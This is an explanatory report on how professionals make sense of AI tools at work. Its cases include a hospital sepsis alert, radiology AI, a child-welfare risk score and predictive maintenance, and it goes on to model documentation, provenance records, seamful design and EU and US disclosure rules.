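A physician who took a score of 60% to mean a 60% chance of sepsis would greatly overestimate the risk, unless the two percentages are based on different ways of counting cases. To interpret the score, physicians need to know how often such alerts are right.

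In *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, Dina Sarro, who co-led the nurses, recalls having no good answer when doctors asked why the AI had flagged a patient. Some doctors reacted to the nurses' calls with indifference or suspicion. The nurses developed new ways of working that made the alerts more acceptable. For example, Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* recounts how they drew on what they knew about the emergency team's schedules. Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, describe this work as repairing the social arrangements that the tool had disrupted.

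Sendak and colleagues report that staff may have trusted the model too much at first but adjusted over time. The nurses also learned to put its alerts in context. An on-screen explanation might have helped Sarro answer the doctors' questions, but it would not have shown her when to call them.

Clinicians also believed that most failures in treating sepsis happened after someone had detected it. Proper treatment involves dozens of steps within six hours, and most of the app's functions help staff keep track of them. Some of the benefit could therefore come from the checklist and a nurse's persistent follow-up rather than from detection.

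The people who built Sepsis Watch wrote the study, although an independently funded anthropologist did the interviews and observation. The study shows that the hospital made the tool part of routine care, but it does not assess the effect on patients, which is the subject of the clinical trial.

### Radiologists who checked the scans

Radiologists in three departments used AI tools, one for lung cancer, one for breast cancer and one for bone age. All three tools had high reported accuracy, but none gave reasons for its results. Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly took the AI's results into account. Those in the other two departments usually ignored the results or accepted them without much thought.

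The lung cancer group checked CT scans for nodules, small spots that may be cancerous. They formed their own opinion first and then clicked to see the places the AI had circled. In most of the cases Lebovitz and colleagues observed, the AI's findings differed from the group's, often because it had marked extra spots.

The radiologists then returned to the scan. They zoomed in on each spot, changed the contrast and looked at the patient's older scans. They also scrolled through the neighbouring slices, because a blood vessel continues from one slice to the next, whereas a nodule ends abruptly. One radiologist checked three unexpected marks this way, rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis.

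They looked for evidence about the patient rather than about the model. A circle was enough to start with because it showed them where to look. This fits the experiments in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they could easily verify its answers. CT scans also allow a different breadth and depth of analysis from mammograms and ordinary X-rays, which may help explain why the other departments behaved differently.

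This result weakens any claim that professionals generally need to know about their colleagues' decisions or the training data. For this task, much of what the radiologists needed was in the patient's images. The group was willing to take the time to check because they valued the tool, which one called "mission-critical". A department that expected AI to speed up every diagnosis might not leave time for the checks that made the tool useful.

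The order of work may also have mattered, because regulatory guidelines required radiologists to make an independent judgment before seeing the AI's result. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* similarly argues that people and AI complement each other through clearly defined roles rather than by continuously merging their decisions.

The study examines how radiologists used the results, not how accurate their diagnoses were. One said that almost everyone has nodules, so finding two more does not necessarily help the patient. Finding them could also lead to unnecessary follow-up scans.

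### A child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County

Since 2016, hotline workers in Allegheny County have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports to investigate. The tool uses hundreds of items from public records to score, from 1 to 20, the risk that the authorities will later remove a child from home. The worker who takes the call recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. To close a case with a score of 18 or more without an investigation, the supervisor must go through an override process. According to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a report from the county's human services department, staff can treat the score as guidance and keep their discretion in all cases.

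Kawakami and colleagues found that workers often disagreed with the score because of something they knew about the family. In one case, the score was apparently higher because the records included the child's father, but he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so workers overrode the score. In another, the score was low, but workers recommended an investigation because a caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative, and the tool did not account for the visits.

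Repeated reports can also raise the score. Workers sometimes concluded from phone calls that separated parents were reporting each other out of spite, but they could enter the allegation only under broad headings such as "Neglect" or "Parent/Child Conflict", which did not convey this explanation.

Workers saw no explanation of the score. The county had published documents about the tool, but it gave workers little information about the model because it feared they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. After using the tool daily for years, most still knew very little about how it worked.

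Workers tried to understand the scores anyway. Some guessed the score before it appeared, as a game. Others made their own counterfactual explanations by calculating the score with and without a particular family member and comparing the results. Colleagues in the open office discussed scores that made no sense to them, although officially only one worker and one supervisor handled each case. One worker wanted a feature for removing a factor to see how the score would change.

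This is good evidence that contextual information doesn't remove the demand for a model explanation, since workers needed both. Recalculating a score without one family member could show how much that person's records affected the score. But workers had to know the family, as in the case of the father in jail, to see when those records should carry little weight in the decision.

A correct model explanation can also confuse people who don't know the data behind it. MIT LIDS's *Making machine learning more useful to high stakes decision makers* describes Sibyl, a set of explanation interfaces for child-welfare workers. If a child has three previous reports and the average child in the database has five, the explanation might show that the three reports lowered the child's risk score. A worker who doesn't know the average could reasonably think the model is broken. Adding one sentence about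 the comparison group would help more than making the attribution more precise.

There is some evidence that workers use their discretion well. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed past decisions in Allegheny County, including some for which the tool had displayed erroneous scores. Overall, workers compensated for the errors. The researchers suspected that workers were checking the scores against information the model did not have, and the later observations support this. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that workers also reduced racial disparities in the tool's recommendations, but smaller disparities alone do not show that workers investigated the right families.

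People who have the authority to override a score may not feel free to do so. Kawakami and colleagues found that organisational pressure affected how much workers relied on the tool, whatever they thought of it. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), an ethnography of two algorithms at a Wisconsin agency, likewise found that staff must fit algorithmic decisions within policy, current practice and the organisation's constraints.

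In the brief Allegheny observations, researchers watched workers take 32 calls, only seven of which led to a recommendation with the tool, and saw two supervisors make 14 decisions. The examples show convincingly that a score can omit relevant facts, but not how often this happens.

### Explanation as shared work

The nurses in Sarro's study and the hotline workers made sense of AI outputs together, mostly by improvising. Herrmann argues that organisations should plan for this shared work and treat explanation as a team task. Herrmann's examples come from predictive maintenance, which uses sensor data to find machines that are likely to fail.

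The pump manufacturer monitors pumps at its customers' sites. Conventional software issues a warning when a reading crosses a set threshold. A machine learning system also looks for outliers, unusual patterns that no existing rule covers. When it finds one, the staff proceed roughly as follows:

1. Data analysts work out which combination of readings caused the system to flag the pump.
2. Service technicians, possibly with the engineers who develop the pumps, judge whether the pattern is a fault or just rare.
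3. If there is a problem, the team takes steps to protect the customer's pump.
4. The team adds a rule to the conventional software, which can display that rule the next time it triggers a warning.

Suppose vibration has risen while the flow of liquid has fallen. An analyst can find this pattern in the data, but a technician may know that it also occurs when a customer starts pumping a thicker liquid. A feature attribution could perhaps replace much of the analyst's work, but not the technician's knowledge, because the type of liquid is not in the sensor data.

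The added rule also preserves what the team has learned. Over time, technicians get better at reading data and analysts learn more about pumps. Herrmann suggests that the same findings could help other departments design more durable pumps, so an explanation can remain useful long after the original outlier is resolved.

The car manufacturer was still introducing its system in a division of about 1,500 staff. False alarms were a serious problem because an operator had to inspect the machine after each warning. Operators often collected several warnings and then decided which were urgent. A model explanation might have helped them choose, but they also had to consider repair schedules and the availability of specialists.

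Some managers wanted only a few "key users" to be able to adjust the system because they feared that operators would change the warning thresholds to give themselves less work. Operators objected that key users would know too little about the individual machines. Allegheny County also worried about manipulation, so it told its workers less about the model. In both cases, a measure meant to prevent misuse could also prevent people with local knowledge from correcting mistakes.

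Herrmann sets out eight dimensions of integrating AI into an organisation, each with four levels of effort. The levels for explanations are:

| Effort | How the organisation uses explanations |
|---|---|
| Zero or low | Hardly at all after the AI's introduction |
| Medium | Individual professionals consult them in exceptional cases |
| High | Teams and specialists work them out together, or prepare them for customers |
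| Very high | The whole organisation uses them to justify decisions, including to its partners |

The pump team's practice belongs at the high level. Sepsis Watch would rank near the bottom for explanations. It would rank much higher on the separate dimension of quality management, because a committee met monthly during the pilot to review progress and staff concerns. An organisation can therefore put a lot of effort into making an AI tool usable and devote very little of it to explaining the model.

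If a company investigates 20 outliers a week, and an analyst and a technician each spend half an hour on every one, the work takes 20 hours of staff time. That time may be well spent if it prevents a major breakdown, but not if almost every outlier is harmless. Herrmann also points out that managers have to set aside time for explanations during normal work.

Herrmann acknowledges that the dimensions and the proposed organisational patterns are "not empirically derived or substantiated", and that the chapter includes no way to measure success. The cases first appeared in publications from 2020 and 2023. They make it plausible that several people must contribute to an explanation, but they do not show that involving several people reduced breakdowns.

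*Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (Simkute, 2024) reaches a compatible conclusion from fieldwork with scientists and AI developers. Experts first need training, support when they start using a system, and continuing contact with its developers. Explanations should build on this support, because a heat map of the results is of little use to a scientist who cannot get the software to work.

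### How typical the clinical findings are

*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, a 2025 review of clinical decision support, gives a more favourable picture of model explanations. It covers 31 studies of medical AI tools with explanations. Clinicians' overall reaction was positive in 20, neutral in 11 and negative in none.

Most of these studies, however, did not examine everyday use. Sixteen relied on surveys, the median study had about 16 participants, and only nine had at least 30. The review also included only studies with an identifiable explanation method, so it could not cover a tool like Sepsis Watch or measure how often hospitals adopt AI without explaining it.

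People who reacted positively to explanations did not always make better decisions. In a study of skin cancer diagnosis with 116 clinicians, explanations increased confidence and trust but did not significantly improve accuracy. In a cardiology study, they made clinicians more confident without changing their decisions. Physicians who used a tool that showed the three main factors behind each prediction did improve their assessments of surgical risk, although the predictions themselves may account for some of the improvement.

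The review supports one of the field studies' findings, that clinicians often treat an AI's output as one piece of evidence among several. When 24 intensive care clinicians tried a system that recommended sepsis treatments, some ignored it, some relied on it, and others considered its advice alongside their own assessment or accepted only parts of it. The lung cancer radiologists similarly accepted two of their tool's marks and rejected a third.

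Two other studies in the review are more directly relevant to contextual information. In one, 63 clinicians evaluated a tool that predicts how much blood a patient will need during chest surgery. They saw the result alone, the result with a SHAP feature attribution, or the result with both SHAP and a clinical explanation. Trust, satisfaction and acceptance were highest with the clinical explanation. In the other study, on diabetes diagnosis, clinicians found advice based on existing healthcare policies easier to understand than the AI's predictions, even when the predictions came with SHAP.

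Both results suggest that clinicians want an AI's output in terms they already use at work. But greater acceptance is an improvement only if the recommendations are good. In another study, 12 radiographers preferred a yes-or-no answer to heat maps. The heat maps often led them to disagree with the AI, so they were the safer format if the AI was wrong in those cases.

### What observation can establish about cause

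Duke's emergency department is enough on its own to show that professionals can act on an AI alert without a model explanation. Observation also uncovers things researchers might not think to include in an experiment, such as workers recalculating a score with one family member left out.

It is much harder to determine how much each factor contributed. Lebovitz and colleagues had an unusually useful comparison because the three departments belonged to one hospital and used similar tools. None of the groups had model explanations, so their absence can't account for why only one group used the results. Attitudes to AI were similar across the departments, which makes them an unlikely cause. But the groups differed in the condition they assessed, the type of image and the tool. An experiment could separate some of these causes by letting only half of the lung cancer radiologists see older scans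 when they check the AI's marks.

Observed workplaces may also be unusual. Kawakami and colleagues note that few public agencies let researchers watch them this closely, and an agency that does may be more willing than others to hear about its problems. People may also work more carefully when a researcher sits beside them taking notes.

The more recent *Better Together* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection that ran for several years and measured outcomes for children. When workers had access to an algorithm's support, hospitalisations for child injuries fell by 21%. The support also prevented two-thirds of the most extreme cases of harm, those in the top 1% of an index. These results are far better evidence that an AI tool helped than a rise in the number of people using it.

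The experiment compared having the algorithm's support with not having it, so it does not show that explanations or contextual information caused the improvement. *Better Together* lists better explainability and presentation of predictions as subjects for future research. It also suggests that workers' expertise was critical, which fits the observations from Allegheny County.

A future experiment could randomly vary what workers see next to the score while researchers sit in on some calls in each group. If one group protected children better, the researchers' notes might show whether its workers had used the extra information or had just spent longer on the phone.

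## Documents and interfaces that disclose data sources and limits

Staff at Duke's hospital could read about the limits of Sepsis Watch on a one-page "Model Facts" sheet. AI developers have several standard documents of this kind, but write most of them for other developers and buyers.

| Document | What it records | Who fills it in | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Why a dataset exists, what it contains, how people collected and cleaned it, and who maintains it | The dataset's creators | Developers choosing data |
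| Model card | Intended uses, test results (ideally for different groups of people), data used and known limits | The model's developers | Other developers, buyers and policymakers |
| FactSheet | The purpose, performance, safety, security and history of a whole AI service | The supplier | Customers and auditors |

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the first of these documents in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowing the idea from the sheets that come with electronic components. They wanted people to fill in the answers rather than software, because the questions are meant to make people think about their data. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) followed with *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. At IBM, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) modelled FactSheets on the declarations manufacturers make when a product meets a standard.

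### How a date gets from the record to the screen

Suppose that the budget figure in the invented pricing example dates from March 2024 and is now more than two years old. Its journey to the seller might go like this:

1. The sales database stores the figure and the date on which someone entered it.
2. An engineer exports the figures to a table for the model. The model only needs the amounts, so the export leaves out the dates.
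3. The data team writes in the datasheet that it refreshes this table every January.
4. The model's developers write in the model card that the budget data are "updated annually".
5. The seller opens the tool and sees "Client's past budget: +$15".

The team refreshed the table in January but copied the old figure again, because nobody had asked the client for a new one. Nobody has written anything false, but a seller who looked up the model card would probably conclude that the figure was less than a year old.

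A longer datasheet would not fix this, because a datasheet describes a whole dataset and the seller is deciding about one client. To show "Budget entered March 2024" on the screen, the company has to keep the date in step 2 and make room for it in step 5.

General facts about the data can be useful too, such as the date of the last data update, which SecureCorp added to Atlas's display.

### How complete the documents are and who reads them

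Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Analysis of 32,111 AI Model Cards*, examined the cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and most often left the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact empty. Readers could therefore more often find out how a model was built than when to doubt it.

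The same team wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and found that adding the cards was moderately associated with more downloads. Downloads measure engagement, so this result gives developers a reason to write cards but doesn't show that anyone chose a better model.

Some evidence suggests that datasheets help the people they were designed for. In *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, Boyd (2021) gave 23 participants a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud as they worked. The eleven who also received a datasheet referred to it, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the others did. These results may not carry over to ordinary work, where no researcher is watching and a dataset's problems may be fewer.

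There is less evidence on end users. Anik and Bunt's participants used plain-language descriptions of training data when they rated their trust in a system, but the researchers had shown them the descriptions. When the chatbot Theta offered links to its sources, most people never opened one.

Expecting every user to read the document may be a mistake. If 400 clinicians each spend 15 minutes on a model card, they spend 100 hours in total, and many will have forgotten it by the time it matters. One specialist could read it in an afternoon and work out which warning should appear on the screen and in which cases.

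### Turning a pipeline's history into an answer

People forget to update forms. Provenance software avoids this by recording each step in a data pipeline as it happens. PROV-O, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, is a common vocabulary for such records. It describes the history of data in terms of entities (such as a table of budgets), activities (such as an export) and agents (such as the engineer who ran it). If the pricing tool's pipeline had recorded every step, a program could trace the $100 recommendation back to the entry from March 2024.

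*Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues, 2026) uses provenance records to check whether a model is interpretable. A company may require interpretability in a contract or specification, but engineers have no agreed way to measure it. The paper replaces the vague requirement with a list of things the pipeline must save, which a tester can check.

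The researchers tried this on two small examples. The first was a linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. The pipeline had to save the training data, test data, preparation steps and resulting formula. The researchers repeated the saved steps in Excel and got the same formula. The second model, which predicted whether someone had a high income, was too complex to reproduce this way, so they saved counterfactual explanations instead. They proposed using these to map which combinations of inputs, such as age, education and weekly working hours, lead to each prediction.

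Reproducing a model helps an auditor investigate a mistake. But no users took part in either test, and a system could pass every check even if its users understood nothing. The checks can also miss a fact that users need. For example, Vonderhaar and colleagues include the date of collection in their general list of what to record, but not in the requirements for either example. Their software also had no proper place for the preparation steps, so they had to store them as model parameters, which they acknowledge is incorrect.

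Kalo, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance*, start from the opposite problem, that these records contain far more detail than most people can use. They argue that an explanation is something the explainer and the listener build together, as a teacher and student do. Their prototype is a chatbot that answers questions about a program that learns to describe a category from examples:

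1. The user asks a question, such as what criteria define an "Oscar-winning actor".
2. The software combines the question with the conversation so far and the provenance record, which covers the data sources and how another program extracted the examples.
3. A large language model uses all this to write an answer.
4. The user asks about whatever is still unclear, and the process repeats.

In one sample conversation, someone asked how the category treats people who won an Oscar for something other than acting. The chatbot replied that the record did not cover this. Users need to be told when the record has such a gap. A seller could similarly ask how old the budget figure is, and then who entered it, without reading the rest of the pipeline's history.

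The test used simulated users, however. A language model played six types of user, each limited to three turns per conversation, and another model graded the conversations from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. Correctness scores were high, between 4.2 and 5.0. Averaged over all seven criteria, conversations with the "data skeptic" scored highest (4.3), and those with the "business strategist", probably the closest to a seller, scored lowest (3.7).

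Kalo and colleagues say there are too many kinds of user and task for testing with end users to be feasible, though they acknowledge doubts about whether simulated users can replace real ones. A study with 20 sellers and one tool is feasible, even if testing every combination may well not be. It should check whether people can tell what comes from the record, because the chatbot can mix provenance with the language model's general knowledge, and a date in a fluent answer might be a guess. Showing the original entry beside the answer would let the user check.

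### Seamful XAI

A provenance record might show that a bank last updated its lending tool in 2020, but not that the lending rules changed in 2021. *Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "seam" for this kind of mismatch between a system's design assumptions and the reality of its use.

In their example, a tool rejects a loan application from Ahmed, one of the bank's best customers. Nadia, the loan officer, finds nothing odd in the tool's list of influential features. But the 2020 version assumes that applicants can have at most three active loans. The new rules allow five, and Ahmed has four. If Nadia knew about the mismatch, she could ask for a manual review.

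A better model explanation might also have helped here. A counterfactual such as "approved with three active loans" would probably alert an officer who knew the current limit, but it would be less useful to a new officer who didn't know it.

The idea comes from research on computing in everyday surroundings. Designers usually try to make technology seamless, so that people need not think about how it works. A seamful design deliberately shows some of the joins, like a map of where the Wi-Fi in a building is weak. Ehsan and colleagues turn this into a procedure for AI:

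1. *Imagine breakdowns.* The team asks what could go wrong, and for whom. An inexperienced loan officer may run into different problems from Nadia's.
2. *Find the seams.* The team asks what it would have to do to cause each breakdown on purpose, a technique that engineers use in fields such as nuclear power. It looks for answers at six stages, from collecting the data to maintaining the finished system, and writes each seam as a contrast between expectation and reality.
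3. *Decide what to show.* A seam earns a place on a "Reflection Card" for users only if it helps them take informed action, justify rejecting the AI's output, or adapt that output to their own purposes. The team can hide the rest.

Nadia's card might read: "Designed for a limit of three active loans. The limit has been five since 2021." A card this short is much easier to use than a complete history of the tool, and the third step gives the team a reason to keep it short.

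Ehsan and colleagues tried the procedure with 43 people, mainly AI practitioners, in sessions that averaged 65 minutes. Participants worked through the loan scenario and then applied the procedure to a product they knew. The researchers report that the procedure helped participants foresee harms, trace them to their causes and think about what users could do with the information.

This is reasonable evidence that practitioners can find seams with some guidance, but weak evidence that the cards help users, because nobody made lending decisions with and without one. Participants had also watched a video explaining why seams can improve explainability before the researchers asked them whether seams do. A bank could run a better test by giving loan officers old applications, some affected by an outdated rule, and checking whether officers with the card overturned the rejections that should be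 overturned.

A bank that knows about the new limit should correct the tool, but an update may take months, especially if the tool belongs to a vendor, and officers need to know about the limit in the meantime. The danger is that the bank never corrects the tool because the card is so much cheaper.

Designers also have to decide how far into the system users should see. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts methods for studying a model's internals to suit non-experts, notes that work on seams in AI has so far dealt with deployment rather than internals. It also treats hiding something as a design decision, since no system reveals everything.

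### The Who, What and How framework

Seamful XAI looks for what might go wrong, the XAI Question Bank starts from the questions users ask, and Dhar and colleagues start from the type of reader.

- *Who* needs the explanation? The framework distinguishes developers, operators such as doctors, validators such as auditors, and subjects such as patients.
- *What* should it explain? Designers choose between a single output and the model's general behaviour, and between the effects of inputs and the model's internal workings. They also consider whether a method needs access to those internals and how much time and computing power it takes.
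- *How* should it reach the reader? It can take the form of numbers, pictures, text or something interactive.

Dhar and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary hospital tool that predicts whether a patient with heart failure will be readmitted within 30 days. The reader is a busy clinician and the hospital has little money for explanations, so the researchers choose SHAP and a bar chart. The top three factors are a recent emergency admission, low sodium and high blood pressure. Their one-sentence summary, however, replaces high blood pressure with "multiple prior readmissions". The error is harmless in an invented example, but it shows how easily a fact can change when an explanation is summarized.

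The example also shows a limitation of the framework. The *What* step lists methods for explaining models, so it naturally leads to a feature attribution. A company that followed it for the pricing tool could end up with the same "+$15" it started with. Dhar and colleagues do say that a responsible explanation should cover what the model cannot know and how it might fail, and they recommend documentation and a way for clinicians to report confusing explanations. But they make these points in their ethical discussion, and none of the framework's three questions prompts designers to look for the missing facts. The framework has also been tested only in this thought experiment so far.

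### Language models that users cannot open

Users of a commercial chatbot cannot inspect the model because it runs on the provider's servers. Ehsan and Riedl argue that access would not help most of them, since the model's billions of parameters mean nothing to a non-expert. In 2023, they asked ChatGPT to summarise a paper they had written. It made up the authors' names, which was easy to spot. It also added a third, "cultural" dimension to a framework that only had a social and a technical one, and even Ehsan almost missed this.

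They propose three ways to help users without looking inside the model. Two are already familiar, showing what colleagues did with the model's outputs and revealing seams. In the third, software questions the model from outside by splitting the user's question into smaller ones whose answers are easier to check. A wrong answer to one of these is a reason to distrust the main answer.

A seller might ask a chatbot whether a client qualifies for an education discount. The software could also ask the chatbot what kind of organisation the client is. If the chatbot describes a hospital as a university, the seller knows not to rely on its answer about the discount. But the chatbot could also answer every such question correctly and still misapply the discount rules, so those correct answers don't prove that its answer about the discount is right.

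Ehsan and Riedl cite earlier research in which such questions made users better at judging whether to trust an answer. Their own paper brings existing work together and includes no new user study.

They also point out that many systems search for documents before the language model writes its answer. A company can show users which documents the search found and how old they are, even if the model is closed. This would give the seller some data provenance, though a list of documents does not show how the model used them.

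### What European law requires

Two provisions of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, deal directly with disclosure. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, circumstances that could lead to risks, and, where appropriate, relevant information about the training data. Article 86 gives people adversely affected by certain AI-assisted decisions the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

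Neither article entitles Nadia to see anything on her screen, although her bank would receive the instructions and Ahmed could ask the bank for an explanation. Article 14 comes closer, because it requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limitations. It does not specify how much of that information must appear next to an individual recommendation.

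These rules probably don't cover the pricing tool. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing an individual's creditworthiness, but not setting the price of a company's software licence.

Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Provision | Systems | Applies from |
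|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14 | High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | Most high-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 |

The amendment did not move the date for Article 86. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so the right may be of little use before then.

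The requirements for medical devices may also become narrower. The European Commission can limit Article 13 where other EU product law already gives equivalent protection, and it must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

The rules make a large exception for older systems. A high-risk system put on the market before the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. At a private bank, the exception therefore covers tools like the one that misled Nadia, which stayed the same while the world around it changed.

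### The American rule and the paperwork objection

The United States has gone further in health care. Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency* describes a rule meant to give clinicians a consistent set of basic information about the algorithms they use. The rule covers software certified under a federal programme. This software supports care at more than 96% of American hospitals.

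According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), developers have to provide detailed "source attributes" for any predictive tool they supply as part of certified software, including its purpose, the data behind it, how it was validated and when they plan to update it. A tool that a hospital builds for itself, as Duke did, would not automatically come with this information.

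Healthcare Dive reports that the "model card" requirements took effect at the beginning of 2025. On 29 December 2025, ASTP/ONC, the agency in charge of them, published *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, which proposes to remove them in full. The agency accepted comments until 27 February 2026.

One of its reasons, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, was a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. This is the most serious form of the paperwork objection, which is that developers spend time on documents and nobody can show that patients benefit.

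The objection is partly right. None of the document studies described here shows that clinicians make better decisions when they have access to such a document, and access does little if most people never click to open it. SalesCorp's experience with its 36-item fact sheet also suggests that people fill in long forms badly or not at all.

But one year is a short time to demonstrate a clinical benefit, and clinicians are not the only people who could use the information. A hospital committee might read that a developer had tested a tool only on adults and decide not to buy it for the children's ward. The document would then have prevented bad recommendations without any clinician opening it. A fair evaluation would therefore have to look at what hospitals buy and what warnings they add, as well as what clinicians read.

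If a hospital can't name anyone who would act on a particular field, the developer should probably stop filling it in. This is a reason to shorten the documents but not abolish them, because a hospital could use the facts in them to write a useful warning.

### Vendors that withhold facts

A company cannot pass on what its supplier won't tell it, which was a problem for both Kuro and Atlas. Many of the largest AI developers disclose little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored them on how much they disclose. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, and training data was one of the areas in which they were most secretive. The index had changed its criteria and added companies, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the same firms had become more secretive.

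Vendors may have good reasons to keep some information confidential, but users rarely need that information. For example, a seller using a pricing tool doesn't need to see its training data, only to know that the data includes no clients from the education sector or ends in 2024. Disclosing such limits reveals little to competitors.

Article 25 of the EU AI Act will require companies that supply components for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information it needs to comply with the Act. Under the 2026 amendment, breaches of this duty can lead to fines. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

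Everyone else has to rely on contracts. Before buying the pricing tool, the company could insist on the date of the latest training data, the types of client on which the vendor tested the tool, and notice of any change to the model. If the vendor refuses, the company can at least display "Vendor has not disclosed when the data end" in that field, so that sellers know the information is missing.

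### Warnings that shift the blame

Disclosure can also shift blame from the company to its employees. If a screen carries the warning "data may be out of date", a seller who follows a bad recommendation can't claim they weren't warned. But the seller can't do much with the warning, because they don't know whether a particular client's figure is old, and they can't distrust every recommendation without giving up on the tool.

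In *Through the Looking-Glass*, a review of transparency in workplace AI systems, Cortiñas-Lorenzo, Lindley and colleagues (2024) warn that transparency can create a false sense of agency. They argue that, besides an explanation of how a system works, workers need to know how the organisation uses it and what happens as a result. For the seller, that includes how managers treat people who ignore a warning and people who heed one and lose the sale.

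Even measures meant to improve accountability can discourage clinicians from opening explanations. Dhar and colleagues recommend logging when clinicians open an explanation and how they use it. The log would help an investigator reconstruct a mistake, but such records also worried some of the American physicians who feared malpractice suits. A hospital that wants clinicians to open explanations should tell them what it logs, who can see the log and whether it could be used against them.

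A fairer warning describes the specific case and tells the user what they can do about it: "This budget figure is from March 2024. Ask the account manager for a new one, or quote up to 15% below the recommended price without approval." Someone in the company must also be responsible for fixing the underlying problem, because if the same warning appears on half of all quotes, the database needs updating.

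Once the AI Act's postponed rules apply, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But the 2026 amendment softened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.
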